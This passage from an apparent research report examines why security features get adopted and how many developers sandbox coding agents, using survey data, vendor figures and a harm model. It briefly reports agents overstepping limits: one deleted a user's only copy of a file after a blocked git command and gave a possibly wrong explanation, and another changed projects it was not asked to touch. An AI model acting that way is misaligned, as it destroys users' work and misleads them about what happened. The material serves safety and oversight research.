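Hand-picked cases can also support a false theory. If 30 of 100 bundled features and 30 of 100 pure ones became popular, bundling would make no difference, but there would still be 2,100 ways (30 × 70) to pair a popular bundled feature with an unpopular pure one. Anyone who wanted four examples could easily find them, probably starting with a famous success and a famous failure such as WhatsApp and PGP. Someone arguing the opposite could choose from another 2,100 pairs. They might start with OpenBSD's sandboxed processes, or with encryption between browsers and websites, which covered most web traffic by 2017 although it gives visitors little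 besides security.

Choosing the pairs at random would solve that problem, but four pairs would still be too few to rule out luck. If bundling made no difference and one feature in each pair was clearly more popular, the bundled feature would still win in all four pairs 1 time in 16. The evidence from these four pairs is weaker than that, because the data on sign-ins lack a count for optional codes and the data on sandboxing lack a matching count for Docker.

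The features in each pair also differ in ways other than the second benefit. Defaults, mandates, subsidies and setup effort could each explain part of the gap. Effort is particularly hard to separate from convenience. People may accept a browser's password manager because it saves them time later (a higher G) or because accepting takes one click (a lower C), and the interviews don't distinguish between these reasons.

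A better study would start with a complete list of security features from some period, such as every one added to the major browsers and operating systems over ten years. The list would include failures as well as successes, including forgotten bundled features. Researchers who didn't know how popular each feature became would decide whether it had a second benefit. They could then compare adoption among features with similar defaults and setup effort.

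An experiment would be better still, and a company that makes a coding agent could run one cheaply. It could turn the sandbox on for two random groups of users who approve commands manually, and remove the permission prompts for sandboxed commands in only one group. Both groups would have the same containment, default and setup effort, so the main difference would be the time saved. If many more people in the group without prompts still had the sandbox on three months later, the second benefit would probably be the reason.

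## Other explanations for adoption: defaults, mandates, subsidies and effort

Until a company runs that experiment, the best evidence on what drives adoption comes from older technologies where one factor changed while others stayed roughly the same. For example, one company turned on a security feature for all its customers within days.

### Paying companies to secure domain names

When someone types a web address, their computer uses the Domain Name System (DNS) to find the site. The original system can't prove that an answer is genuine, so an attacker can forge one and send the person to a fake site. DNSSEC, introduced in 1997, adds digital signatures to the answers. It is almost purely a security feature, because it doesn't make a website faster or easier to run.

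Setting it up takes two steps:

1. Whoever runs the domain's DNS records, often the registrar that sold the domain, publishes a public key and signs the records.
2. The registrar sends a fingerprint of the key to the registry, the organisation in charge of a whole ending such as .com or .nl.

If nobody does step 2, the signatures are useless because other computers have no way to check them.

The Dutch and Swedish registries gave registrars a yearly discount for each correctly signed domain. Chung, van Rijswijk-Deij and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Role of Registrars in DNSSEC Deployment*, counted the domains that had at least completed step 1 at the end of 2016:

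| Ending | Yearly discount per domain | Domains with a published key |
|---|---|---|
| .nl | €0.28 | 51.6% |
| .se | 10 kronor (about $1.10) | 46.7% |
| .org | None | 1.1% |
| .net | None | 1.0% |
| .com | None | 0.7% |

The discount of 28 cents per domain a year goes to the registrar, which can sign all its customers' domains with the same software. A registrar with 100,000 .nl domains would save €28,000 a year, though 28 cents would hardly persuade the owner of one website.

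The table doesn't prove that the money made the difference, because the Dutch registry also encouraged signing in other ways. According to SIDN's *DNSSEC adoption heavily dependent on incentives and active promotion*, it paid for a two-day training course, added DNSSEC to the free software it gives registrars, and clarified that registrars could sign domains without asking the owners.

Comparing how one registrar treats different domain endings is more informative. Loopia, in Sweden, and KPN, in the Netherlands, completed step 1 for every ending but by default completed step 2 only for their own country's. When Chung and colleagues bought .com domains from them and asked for step 2, both companies did it, so they clearly could have done it for every customer.

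The discount isn't the only possible reason. Both companies deal directly with their home registry but sell .com domains through a partner, which makes step 2 more work. Binero, another Swedish registrar, is a better test because it deals directly with the registries for .com, .net, .org and .se. It had fully set up DNSSEC on 92.9% of its .se domains but only 37.8% of the others. This is good evidence that the discount mattered, although it comes from one company.

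Some registrars adopted DNSSEC without needing a discount for every top-level domain. TransIP, a Dutch company, set it up on about 99% of its domains under .com, .net, .org and .nl. Perhaps the .nl discount paid for building the system, and extending it to .com then cost very little. TransIP's rate for .se was only 48.4% because its partner there started supporting DNSSEC late.

By 2018, .nl had 3 million signed domains, still roughly half of its total. According to SIDN Labs' *DNSSEC metrics*, the registry now pays only for domains signed with secure, modern algorithms. Elsewhere, getting the fingerprint to the registry was still a major obstacle in 2025, even though engineers had published several standards for automating it.

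### Defaults and small amounts of effort

The same study has some of the best evidence on defaults. In March 2015, the Dutch company PCExtreme turned on DNSSEC for its customers' .com, .net and .org domains. The share with working DNSSEC rose from 0.44% to 98.3% in ten days. PCExtreme received no discount for these domains, and the rise was too fast to have come from customers individually deciding to adopt DNSSEC.

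Other companies left the choice to customers. These are the shares of .com, .net and .org domains with DNSSEC at the end of 2016:

| Company | What the customer had to do | Domains with DNSSEC |
|---|---|---|
| PCExtreme | Nothing | 97.0% |
| OVH | Choose a free option | 25.9% |
| Cloudflare | Choose a free option, then copy the fingerprint to the registrar | 1.1% |
| GoDaddy | Pay $35 a year | 0.02% |

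This comparison is weaker than PCExtreme's before-and-after figures because the companies have different customers and Cloudflare had offered DNSSEC for only 13 months. But one of Cloudflare's numbers doesn't depend on who its customers are. Of the domains whose owners had turned DNSSEC on at Cloudflare, 39% had no fingerprint at the registry. Those owners wanted the protection but didn't get it, usually because they hadn't copied the fingerprint across or their registrar didn't support DNSSEC.

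Customers can easily miss even a free option. An administrator at one registrar told Chung and colleagues that uptake might be low because the purchase page listed free DNSSEC alongside paid extras. Some customers also believed that DNSSEC caused technical problems.

### Requiring signatures on software packages

Developers download other people's code as packages from public registries. If a package's maintainer signs it, users can check that nobody has replaced it. Signing is extra work for the maintainer and mostly protects other people, so it is a good test of whether rules can work when people are reluctant to follow them.

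Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues (2024), in *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*, compared registries with different policies. Maven Central, for Java, has required signatures since 2005. PyPI, for Python, made them optional and later discouraged them. Docker Hub, for container images, has a dedicated signing tool, and Hugging Face, for AI models, has no policy. These are the results for 2023:

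| Registry | Policy | Signed | Valid, among those signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central | Required | 97.1% | 72.9% |
| Docker Hub | Optional, with a dedicated tool | 1.0% | 100% |
| PyPI | Discouraged, then removed in May | 0.2% | 48.4% |
| Hugging Face | None | 0.1% | 23.9% |

From 2015 to 2023, the signing rate was 94.1% on Maven Central and 1.2% on PyPI, which accepted signatures for most of that period. Both used the same signing technology, PGP, so the technology can't explain the gap. Java and Python developers may also differ, but probably not enough to explain a gap that large.

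The requirement got people to sign, but not always correctly. About a quarter of Maven Central's signatures failed the study's check, mostly because of expired or missing keys. That share slightly overstates the errors made when signing, because it includes signatures whose keys expired later. Docker Hub's tool prevents most such errors by checking each signature as it is created, but hardly anyone used the tool. The obvious next step is to combine a requirement with a good tool, which no registry had done when Schorlemmer and colleagues wrote.

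Smaller changes in policy had smaller effects. In March 2018, PyPI removed the parts of its website that encouraged signing, and its signing rate fell. In September 2019, Docker Hub began showing more information about where images came from, and its rate rose, but by 2023 it was down to 1.0% again. These before-and-after tests aren't very reliable, because one of them also found a significant change at Docker Hub around the time of PyPI's decision, which shouldn't have affected Docker Hub.

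#### Did attacks make people sign?

News of attacks should raise A, the loss a person expects to avoid. Schorlemmer and colleagues looked for changes in software signing after six major attacks, three government actions and three new industry standards, and found no clear effect. Signing on Docker Hub barely changed after a break-in there in April 2019 forced over 100,000 users to secure their accounts. The SolarWinds attack of December 2020, in which attackers inserted malicious code into a company's official software updates, also had little effect.

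The study used a strict threshold for statistical significance. Three of its six formal comparisons around these two attacks would have passed the more common 5% threshold, although the differences were small. It is therefore safer to conclude that attacks had no large effect than that they had no effect. Signing wouldn't have prevented every attack on the list, so some maintainers may have reasonably decided that news of the attacks was no reason to start signing.

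Maintainers who had signed once were much more likely to sign again. On Docker Hub, the chance that a given image version was signed rose from 2.5% to 88.3% if an earlier version had a signature. Schorlemmer and colleagues take this as evidence that getting started is the main barrier. Self-selection could also explain the pattern, since maintainers who care about signing would sign both the first version and later ones.

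PyPI no longer accepts new PGP signatures, so its figure won't recover unless maintainers use a different system.

### Free certificates and browser warnings

HTTPS encrypts the connection between a browser and a website, and it requires the site to have a certificate. Site owners once typically had to buy one and install it by hand. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit service that launched in late 2015, made certificates free and automatic. *Let's Encrypt* (Aas, Barnes and colleagues, 2019) describes how hosting companies and makers of web server software built the service into their products, so many site owners had little or nothing to do.

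The abstract of *Let's Encrypt* reports 223 million domain names with certificates by January 2019. ISRG (2019), which runs the service, reports that the encrypted share of page loads worldwide rose from 39% to over 80% in the service's first four years. HTTPS is now the norm on the web, but DNSSEC, which predates most of this growth by 20 years, never became the norm under .com.

It's hard to know how much of the rise to credit to lower effort, because browser makers were also pressing websites to encrypt over the same years. Chrome began marking unencrypted login and payment pages as "Not secure" in January 2017, and all unencrypted pages in July 2018. Google had also said in 2014 that it would rank encrypted sites slightly higher in search results. Both measures gave site owners a reason to encrypt that was unrelated to their own risk of attack.

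Page loads are also an imperfect measure of what Let's Encrypt achieved, because a few large websites account for many of them and could always afford certificates. The number of domain names is better evidence that small sites benefited, but some of those sites would have bought certificates anyway once Chrome began warning their visitors. Lower effort and browser pressure probably reinforced each other, because a warning is more effective when the owner can fix the problem for free in a few minutes.

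### Colleagues, managers and an easier job

To find out which developers use tools that search code for security vulnerabilities, *Quantifying Developers’ Adoption of Security Tools* (Witschey, Zielinska and colleagues, 2015) surveyed developers at 14 companies and on five mailing lists for users of such tools. Respondents rated their agreement with statements on a five-point scale. For each statement, the study calculated how much the odds of using security tools rose with each extra point of agreement.

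To see what these odds mean, suppose 20% of people who are neutral about a statement use security tools. The last column shows the share we would expect among people who agree with it:

| Statement | Increase in odds per point | Expected share of users |
|---|---|---|
| I have seen what others do using security tools | 4.46 times | 53% |
| My superiors expect me to use them | 4.37 times | 52% |
| They make, or would make, my job easier | 3.62 times | 48% |
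| I work on software for which security is very important | 1.49 times | 27% |

This is the only study here that measures a second benefit alongside several rival causes. Believing that the tools make work easier predicted use much better than working on software that needs to be secure. In a model that included all the statements at once, this belief was still one of the strongest predictors, associated with 2.9 times the odds of use. Seeing what others do with the tools was associated with 3.7 times the odds.

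However, people may believe the tools are helpful because they already use them, and may have seen colleagues use them because their workplace requires the tools. Witschey and colleagues acknowledge that their survey can't establish causes, although their earlier interviews support some of the links.

The way respondents were recruited could also exaggerate several of the differences between users and non-users. The first round, at the companies, included few people who used security tools, so the second round recruited from mailing lists about those tools. Of the 123 users in the combined sample, 59 came from the lists, compared with 2 of the 132 non-users. People who join such a list have probably seen what others do with the tool, so the comparison is partly between enthusiasts and ordinary employees.

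In more recent surveys, developers who work alone or with few resources still underuse security tools. This fits Witschey and colleagues' results, since these developers have fewer coworkers to watch and often have no manager who expects them to use the tools.

### When bundling puts people off

People can also dislike a change that comes with a safeguard. Vaniea, Rader and Wash (2014), in *Betrayed by Updates*, interviewed 37 graduate students without technical training about software updates on Windows. Updates often combine security fixes with new features, and the interviewees mostly judged them by the features.

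Apple's iTunes 11 was a common complaint because it removed the navigation bar and rearranged the program. One woman refused all later iTunes updates after a new version stopped her from managing the songs on her old iPod. Others put off updating because they had read complaints online. None of them connected iTunes with security, but they were also missing security fixes. The program can display web pages, and a single earlier version had fixed 163 vulnerabilities.

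In the break-even formula, the update had a negative G for these users. A feature that a vendor sees as a benefit may mean an hour of relearning for a user. The Cursor user who asked to keep the allowlists without the sandbox had a similar complaint, since one setting combined the useful allowlists with a sandbox that kept failing.

The study is small and relies on people's memories, so it can't be used to estimate how common this is. Later research found that bad experiences also lead Android users to turn off automatic updates. Vaniea and Rashidi note in *Tales of Software Updates* that people sometimes welcome the changes, so combining features with fixes can presumably attract some users too.

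Vaniea and colleagues suggest separating security fixes from other changes, but doubt that this would be enough unless users could easily tell the two apart. Another solution is to install updates without asking, as Windows now does by default on home computers, but people who don't understand a default may turn it off by accident, or think it is on when it isn't. Wash, Rader and colleagues (2014), in *Out of the Loop*, compared what 37 Windows users believed about their computers with records of what the computers were doing. They found that 28 misunderstood what was happening, and over half couldn't get the computer to do what they intended.

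### Why projects make their builds reproducible

A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source code in the same environment gets an identical file. As *reproducible builds in language package managers* (2026) explains, people can then check that nobody tampered with an official program between the source code and the download by building it again and comparing the two files. Reproducible builds are a bundled security feature because they also make faults easier to trace and let companies reuse earlier build results.

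Fourné, Wermke and colleagues (2023), in *It's like flossing your teeth*, interviewed 24 people involved in the effort to make builds reproducible. For 18 of them, better software quality was the main motive. Businesses cared most about caching. One developer's company started making its builds reproducible because undeclared dependencies kept breaking them. Each failure took about half a day to fix, and some 500 people couldn't build anything in the meantime. That could waste up to about 250 person-days per failure.

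So the second benefit was a strong motive for people already involved. But 13 of the 24 also gave reasons against the work. It takes a lot of effort, and some organisations don't support it. Projects also depend on code from other projects, whose maintainers have to accept the necessary changes. One interviewee said "the most common interaction with upstream is silence", meaning that those maintainers usually ignore the proposed changes. A project can also lose its reproducible status when someone discovers a new source of variation.

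Fourné and colleagues recruited mainly from the Reproducible Builds project's mailing list and summit, so nearly everyone they interviewed was an enthusiast. We can learn from the interviews why enthusiasts took part, but not whether the second benefit persuades other developers. Fourné and colleagues also report that interest grew after the SolarWinds attack, while Schorlemmer and colleagues found little change in package signing. An attack may motivate a small group of experts without changing what most maintainers do.

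Adoption is very uneven. At the time of the interviews, 95.5% of Debian's packages for ordinary PCs were reproducible, as were 88.7% of the core packages of Arch Linux, another distribution. Much of the software industry, however, considered the goal distant or unrealistic. Linux distributions get the same second benefit as everyone else, but they also have a central team that can do much of the work for thousands of packages. In *An Empirical Study on Reproducible Packaging in Open-Source Ecosystems*, Benedetti, Solarin and colleagues (2025) still wrote that the integrity of software builds had received limited attention over the past 40 years.

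### Which causes the studies can separate

These studies show the effect of a default most clearly. PCExtreme changed one setting and its customers did nothing, so we can be confident that the new default caused the jump. Anyone who doesn't look for the setting has no decision to make. However, DNSSEC is invisible to a website's owner when it works, so few people had a reason to turn it off. A sandbox that blocks a developer's commands every day is much easier to notice, so more people would probably disable it.

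The evidence on mandates is almost as strong. Maven Central's requirement began ten years before the data did, so there is no before-and-after comparison, but it's hard to think of another explanation for the gap between its 94.1% signing rate and PyPI's 1.2%. PyPI's low rate suggests that few of Maven Central's maintainers would have signed voluntarily. A mandate can get unwilling maintainers to sign, although the invalid signatures show that they may not do it correctly.

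A second benefit plausibly makes people more willing to adopt a safeguard, but the studies only suggest it. Witschey and colleagues found a correlation, and Fourné and colleagues interviewed people who were already convinced. The DNSSEC discounts are better evidence that companies respond to a private reward, but the reward was money rather than saved time, and in the Netherlands it came with training and free software. The evidence that lower effort increases adoption has similar problems. Let's Encrypt arrived while browser makers were also pressing websites to use HTTPS. The drop-outs at Cloudflare show that an extra step can stop willing people, but not how many more would have signed up if it had been easier.

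These causes can also work in sequence. The Dutch discount gave registrars a reason to sign domains, and many then made signing the default, so nobody had to persuade the owners. A second benefit might spread sandboxes the same way. If a vendor turns its sandbox on by default because customers dislike permission prompts, the second benefit caused the adoption, even if most users never think about that benefit. A survey asking users why they have a sandbox would miss this, so researchers would also need to ask vendors why they chose the default.

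## How many developers contain their agents, and what stops the rest

Nobody has published a reliable count of the developers who run their coding agents in a sandbox. The closest figure comes from a survey of 68 people. Companies and larger surveys have better data on how often developers let agents act without asking permission.

### The SideKernel survey

Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, surveyed developers before building a sandbox for Macs. Of the 80 people who responded, 68 used coding agents:

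| Use of an isolation environment for coding agents | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use one now | 26 | 38.2% |
| Used one but stopped | 7 | 10.3% |
| Never used one | 35 | 51.5% |

Prasakis recruited people through professional contacts, a startup community in Zurich, and online groups at Georgia Tech. A third of the agent users worked in cybersecurity. Prasakis treats the results as informal signals and thinks real adoption is probably well below 38%. Even with a random sample of 68, the true figure could be anywhere from about 28% to 50% because of sampling error.

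The survey may also have missed some people who had a sandbox. Of the 35 who said they had never used an isolation environment, 7 explained that their agent's built-in sandboxing was sufficient. They probably thought the question was about separate tools, which is what current users named: Docker Sandboxes, full virtual machines, a tool called nono, and spare computers. Counting those 7 would raise the share to 33 of 68, or 49%. But some of the 7 may have used Claude Code, whose sandbox is off by default, and wrongly assumed it was on.

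People who had never used a sandbox could give several reasons:

| Reason | People out of 35 |
|---|---|
| Never considered it | 21 (60%) |
| Didn't know of any good options | 11 (31.4%) |
| Security benefit didn't seem worth the effort | 9 (25.7%) |
| Built-in sandboxing was sufficient | 7 (20%) |
| Looked into it, but it seemed too difficult | 4 (11.4%) |

Of the 7 people who had stopped using a sandbox, 6 said the security benefit wasn't worth the effort. The group is tiny, but their opinion deserves some weight because they had tried one. None of the reported answers mentions time saved, so we can't tell whether anyone had considered it.

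### Bypass mode and broad permissions

Anthropic has data on far more people, but it covers permission prompts rather than sandboxes. In June 2026:

- 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode.
- 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.
- 49.5% of active command-line users had manually written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. This share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

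These figures don't measure how many people worked without containment. Some of the bypass sessions may have run inside a virtual machine, as Anthropic recommends, and many of the other sessions probably had no sandbox. The 62% also combines people who skip every prompt with people who once clicked a button for a harmless command.

The rules people write are often broader than they look. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python, which is almost as broad. It's unclear whether these are percentages of all users or only of users with rules. If they are of all users, almost everyone who writes a rule writes a very broad one.

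All these figures are from before auto mode became the default. In auto mode, Claude Code ignores rules broad enough to let the agent run any code.

UpGuard (2026), a security company, found similar habits in 18,470 Claude Code settings files that developers had published on GitHub. These are some of the commands that the files let Claude run without asking:

| Command | What it can do | Share of files |
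|---|---|---|
| `find` | Search for files, and run other programs on them | 29.0% |
| `rm` | Delete files | 22.2% |
| `curl` | Download and upload data | 21.3% |
| `git push` | Send code to a shared repository | 19.7% |
| `python` | Run any Python script | 14.5% |

The percentages may be too high for developers in general. People normally keep these files private, so those who publish them may be less careful than most. Developers who have never given Claude a standing permission may not have such a file.

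Only 1.1% of the files contained a rule forbidding anything. Developers were using the feature to allow commands, which saves time, but rarely to forbid them, which only reduces risk. This fits the idea that people respond more to convenience than to safety. Effort could also explain it, because Claude Code offers to create an "allow" rule when it asks for permission, while a developer has to think of a "deny" rule in advance.

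### Surveys about unattended agents

Developers sound more cautious in surveys. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* describes a late April 2026 survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals, in which 63% said they rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot and 60% said they block agents from making unapproved system changes.

Notion (2026) reports on a survey it helped run of 1,048 people who build with AI. Among those using agents, 25% give them full autonomy, 65% let them change data with a person involved, and 10% let them only read data.

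These results are compatible with Anthropic's. If the 37% of people who use autopilot more than rarely used it in two thirds of their sessions, and everyone else never used it, about 25% of all sessions would be on autopilot, the same as Claude Code's share of bypass sessions. Some people may also believe they approve an agent's changes themselves when a broad rule approves most of them.

Neither survey gives a figure for sandboxing. *The 2026 State of AI Engineering* (Yaron, 2026) lists human approval and restricted permissions as the most common controls, and sandboxing among several less common ones. Many of the agents it covers may not be coding agents, since the respondents included founders and product staff.

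OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the share of Codex users who turn on full access, the setting that removes the sandbox. The nearest figure comes from Trębacz and colleagues, who reported in April 2026 that Auto-review accounted for most of the text that Codex's desktop app processed inside OpenAI. Auto-review keeps the sandbox on, so full access must have accounted for less than half. But this figure is weighted toward heavy users, and OpenAI's staff had particular reason to try their company's new feature.

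### What people find difficult

Prasakis also asked the 33 current and former sandbox users about problems. They could choose more than one:

| Problem | People out of 33 |
|---|---|
| Ports, local servers or networking | 8 |
| Setting everything up again from scratch | 8 |
| Sharing files with the sandbox | 7 |
| Managing several sandboxes | 5 |
| Initial installation | 5 |
| Slowness | 4 |
| Crashes | 3 |
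| Sandbox runs a different operating system | 3 |
| Usual tools don't work inside | 2 |

Nine of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulties.

#### Ports and networking

If an agent starts a web server on port 8000 inside a virtual machine, the browser on the developer's laptop can't open the page until something forwards that port. Prasakis tested five sandboxes that run on a Mac. Three, Microsandbox, Shuru and SmolVM, can forward a port only if the developer names it before the sandbox starts, which is awkward when the agent chooses the port. Docker Sandboxes needs one command while the sandbox is running, and SideKernel forwards new ports automatically. Prasakis designed both SideKernel and the tests, so the comparison isn't neutral.

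Developers may also have to allow internet connections by hand. In a guide to Docker Sandboxes, the University of Cambridge tells developers to check a log when the sandbox blocks a site, then run a second command to allow it. That should take less than a minute, but only once the developer realises that the sandbox caused the failure.

#### Rebuilding a familiar setup

A new virtual machine doesn't have the developer's shell settings, tools, logins or agent plugins. Some people in Prasakis's survey wanted to save a working setup as a template, and some asked for sandboxes that were "nearly invisible".

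Software can do much of this work. *Coding Agents in KVM* (Nagashima, 2026) describes a tool that creates an Ubuntu virtual machine with a desktop and four coding agents already installed, including Codex and Claude Code. The user still has to supply credentials and decide which services to trust. Even a perfect template wouldn't solve every problem. For example, a Linux virtual machine on a Mac can't test a native Mac app.

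#### Sharing files

The Cambridge guide shows how to share a folder outside the project with Docker's sandbox by naming the folder when the sandbox starts, and advises doing so only if the agent really needs that folder.

Copying in a single file later can be more annoying. In Docker Sandboxes, Microsandbox and SmolVM, the developer has to open another terminal, remember the sandbox's name and type the destination. Of the five, only SideKernel let Prasakis paste a screenshot straight into a Claude session. None of the five notified programs inside the sandbox when someone edited a file on the Mac, so a development server that normally reloads after each edit might keep running the old code.

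Nagashima's tool doesn't share any folders with the user's computer, which is safer but means that people must export their results. It does share the clipboard. Nagashima acknowledges that this can expose copied text to the virtual machine but decided the convenience was worth it.

#### Commands that fail or hang

Posts on Cursor's forum show how these failures can look to a user, though not how common they are.

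In *Sandboxed shell commands intermittently hang indefinitely*, a user reports that in one session about one in three sandboxed commands never finished. Even `echo`, which just prints text, could hang. A reply explains that the sandbox scans the project's files before each command, and that the scan can stall when Docker Desktop shares those files into a container. The first workaround it suggests is turning the sandbox off.

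The user who wanted allowlists without the sandbox, in *Allow list disappears unless you choose sandbox*, also temporarily lost a file containing hours of work. According to the agent, the sandbox blocked part of a Git command that was setting changes aside. The agent then deleted the incomplete saved copy, which held the only version of the file. The user recovered it by asking the agent to replay the conversation. The agent's explanation may be wrong, but the risk is plausible, because a command that a sandbox stops halfway can leave files in a worse state than one that finishes or never starts.

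A third user, sergey-ltk, complained in *Deep dive on sandbox* that sandbox failures confused the model and always led to an approval request anyway. This user had switched to an allowlist without a sandbox and saw no clear reason to have one. One reply said the sandbox was meant to limit what commands can do when the model makes a mistake. Another suggested Cursor's automated reviewer to reduce approval requests. So even the sandbox's defenders recommended it mainly for safety and suggested a different feature for saving time.

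### How much a sandbox slows the agent

Nobody seems to have published measurements of how much an ordinary local sandbox slows a coding agent. Nagashima lists start-up time, memory and maintenance as drawbacks of a virtual machine but doesn't measure them. In Prasakis's survey, only 4 of 33 people complained that a sandbox was slow or slowed down their computer.

A rough calculation suggests that a sandbox's delays matter less than its failures. If the sandbox adds a tenth of a second to each of an agent's 500 daily actions, the agent loses about 4 minutes in a working week. The delay would have to reach 0.7 seconds per action to add up to half an hour, the weekly upkeep in the worked example, and the developer might not be waiting for all of it. But if a developer takes 5 minutes to notice that a command has hung, six such commands a week would also waste half an hour.

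### Why a feature that saves time has so few users

Only a minority of a technical, security-minded group had set up a sandbox, which seems odd if sandboxes save time. Four explanations are plausible.

**People haven't thought of it.** This is the most common reason for not using a sandbox in Prasakis's survey. So many of these people work in security that they must know what a sandbox is, but they had probably never thought of using one for a coding agent. Of the 47 respondents who had considered it, 26 use a sandbox, or 55%. If the 21 who had never considered it adopted at the same rate, there would be about 12 more users, and overall adoption would rise from 38% to 56%. That is probably too optimistic, because people who have already looked into sandboxes are likely to be keener on them. Lack of awareness could therefore explain much of the low adoption, but not all of it.

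**Setup doesn't seem to be the main reason people never start using sandboxes.** Only 4 of the 35 non-users said they had looked into sandboxes and found them too difficult. Setup could become a bigger obstacle if more people tried, since 8 of the 33 who had used a sandbox complained about setting everything up again. Some of the 9 who didn't think a sandbox was worth the effort may also have been thinking of setup.

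**Bypass mode is just as fast.** A developer can remove prompts with one flag, or many of them with one broad rule, without configuring ports or copying files. Anthropic's figures show that many people do this, but not that they would otherwise have set up a sandbox, and Prasakis's reported answers don't mention bypass mode. Anthropic reports that the payroll company Gusto adopted the automated reviewer to stop prompt fatigue from pushing its engineers into bypass mode. A company looking for a safer way to avoid prompts may therefore choose something other than a sandbox.

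**The saving is smaller than advertised.** By the earlier estimates, a sandbox saves 0.1 to 2.1 hours a week compared with manual prompts, but only about half a minute once an automated reviewer is on. The 6 former users who found the security benefit not worth the effort fit this explanation, because a large time saving might have kept them. But the 9 current users with no significant difficulties may benefit overall even if the sandbox saves them very little time.

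The easier it is to avoid prompts some other way, such as with bypass mode, the less time a sandbox saves. This is probably the main reason more developers don't sandbox their agents. It may also explain why some don't know about sandboxes, because a developer who has already silenced the prompts has little reason to look for another solution.

### Products with the sandbox on by default

Codex turns its sandbox on by default, while Claude Code and GitHub Copilot leave theirs off. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven agents and describes Codex as having the most extensive safety controls, including a sandbox for three operating systems. Some agents offer little containment. Mini-SWE-Agent, a research agent of about 100 lines, limits only each task's cost and number of steps.

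Containment is probably much more common among Codex users, given how strongly defaults affected the use of other security features. Codex's rate would fall to the 38% in Prasakis's survey only if 62% of its users turned the sandbox off. Trębacz and colleagues warn that some people do that out of frustration with blocked network calls, but there is no sign that nearly that many do. We can't check, because none of the available sources gives the share of users whose commands run in a sandbox for any of these products.

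Prasakis's survey shows how much this missing information matters. It includes 26 Codex users and 26 people who said they used a sandbox, and the two groups may overlap. If they don't overlap and every Codex user kept the default sandbox, 52 of the 68 people surveyed (76%) had a sandbox for at least some of their work. If every Codex user without a separate sandbox turned the default off, only 26 (38%) did.

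Even a correct count of people could mislead, because someone who uses two agents might contain one and not the other. Of the 68 people, 59 used Claude Code, so at least 17 of the 26 Codex users used both.

### Data that would settle the question

Vendors could show how often developers contain their agents by publishing the share of sessions that ran commands inside a sandbox. They should report separate figures for users who turned the sandbox on and users who got it by default, and say how many still had it on three months later. It would also help to know how many bypass sessions run inside a container or virtual machine, though vendors may not always be able to detect this.

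A large survey could cover developers who use several products. JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) draws on a survey of over 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026. If a random sample that large were asked about sandboxes, the margin of error would be below 1 percentage point, compared with about 11 points for a sample of 68. A survey about sandboxes should ask separately about built-in sandboxes, separate products and cloud agents, so that nobody has to guess what counts. It should also offer "bypass mode is fast enough" as a reason for not using one.

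A vendor whose sandbox is off by default could help separate the four explanations by randomly dividing its users into three groups. One would get a message explaining the sandbox, another would get the message and a sandbox already configured for their project, and the third would get neither.

- If the message alone raises use, many people simply hadn't thought of it.
- If use rises only when the sandbox comes already configured, setup was the obstacle.
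- If people who approve commands manually adopt the sandbox but people in bypass mode don't, bypass mode is probably meeting the same need.
- If many people try the sandbox and turn it off within a few weeks, it either saves too little time or fails too often. The vendor's logs of failed commands could help show which.

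## Whether containment adopted for productivity still reduces risk

Even a complete count of sandbox users wouldn't show how much harm sandboxes prevent. A developer who gets a sandbox may respond by giving the agent longer tasks and watching it less. The sandbox's designers may also have left out stricter limits to make it more convenient.

### Longer tasks with less supervision

Anthropic presents lighter supervision as a benefit of containment, writing that "a tight perimeter also means you can relax oversight". It publishes an example container so that developers can leave Claude Code unattended. Whether this lowers risk overall depends on three quantities:

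expected harm = number of actions × chance of harm per action × damage per harm

A sandbox mainly limits the damage a bad action can do. Longer tasks involve more actions, and less supervision can make a bad action more likely to go through.

In this invented example, an agent takes 100,000 actions a year without a sandbox. One in 50,000 does harm, which takes an average of 10 hours to repair. A sandbox reduces the average to 2 hours.

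| | Actions per year | Chance of harm per action | Damage per harm | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sandbox | 100,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 10 hours | 20 hours |
| Sandbox, same use | 100,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 2 hours | 4 hours |
| Sandbox, three times the actions | 300,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 2 hours | 12 hours |
| Sandbox, three times the actions and less supervision | 300,000 | 1 in 25,000 | 2 hours | 24 hours |

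This sandbox prevents 80% of the damage, so total harm falls unless the number of harmful actions rises more than fivefold. A sandbox that prevented only half the damage would stop helping once harmful actions doubled.

Even in the last row, the developer might be happy with the result, because the agent does three times as much work and the harm per 100,000 actions falls from 20 hours to 8. But customers whose data leaks get none of the extra output, so only the total harm matters to them.

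The remaining 2 hours of damage come from things the sandbox allows, such as changes to the project. One developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change only one project, but it changed others too. A sandbox around the workspace would have allowed this, and longer tasks create more opportunities for such changes.

The increase in actions also depends on how the developer worked before. Someone in bypass mode already leaves the agent unattended, so a sandbox can reduce the damage without giving them much reason to run it longer. The same is probably true of someone with an automated reviewer. Developers who switch from manual prompts can increase the agent's workload and reduce supervision by more, so the safety gain is most likely to shrink for them.

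Some developers may also rely on a sandbox that is too weak for how they use it. Anthropic warns that Claude Code's built-in sandbox isn't sufficient for fully unattended work because it covers only shell commands. A developer who turned it on to avoid permission prompts could easily miss that limit.

### Do people take more risks when they feel protected?

Salerno and colleagues found that developers who relaxed inside a sandbox still checked the agent's requests to leave it. In the survey, 55.1% said they were more likely to grant permission if safeguards limited risky actions. One person wanted to restrict agents to chosen folders and tools so they wouldn't have to watch them constantly. These are self-reports, so they don't show how much more risk anyone took.

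Yan's experiment on permission prompts offers weak evidence from actual decisions. A third group of participants first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later.

In that group, the agent carried out 60% of the actions that went beyond the user's request, compared with 40% among people who had set no rules and approved each action themselves. The two groups' ratings of their control didn't differ reliably. Setting rules may have made people feel protected, but Yan's experiment can't identify the reason for the difference. It also tested rules rather than sandboxes, and its participants came from outside the software industry.

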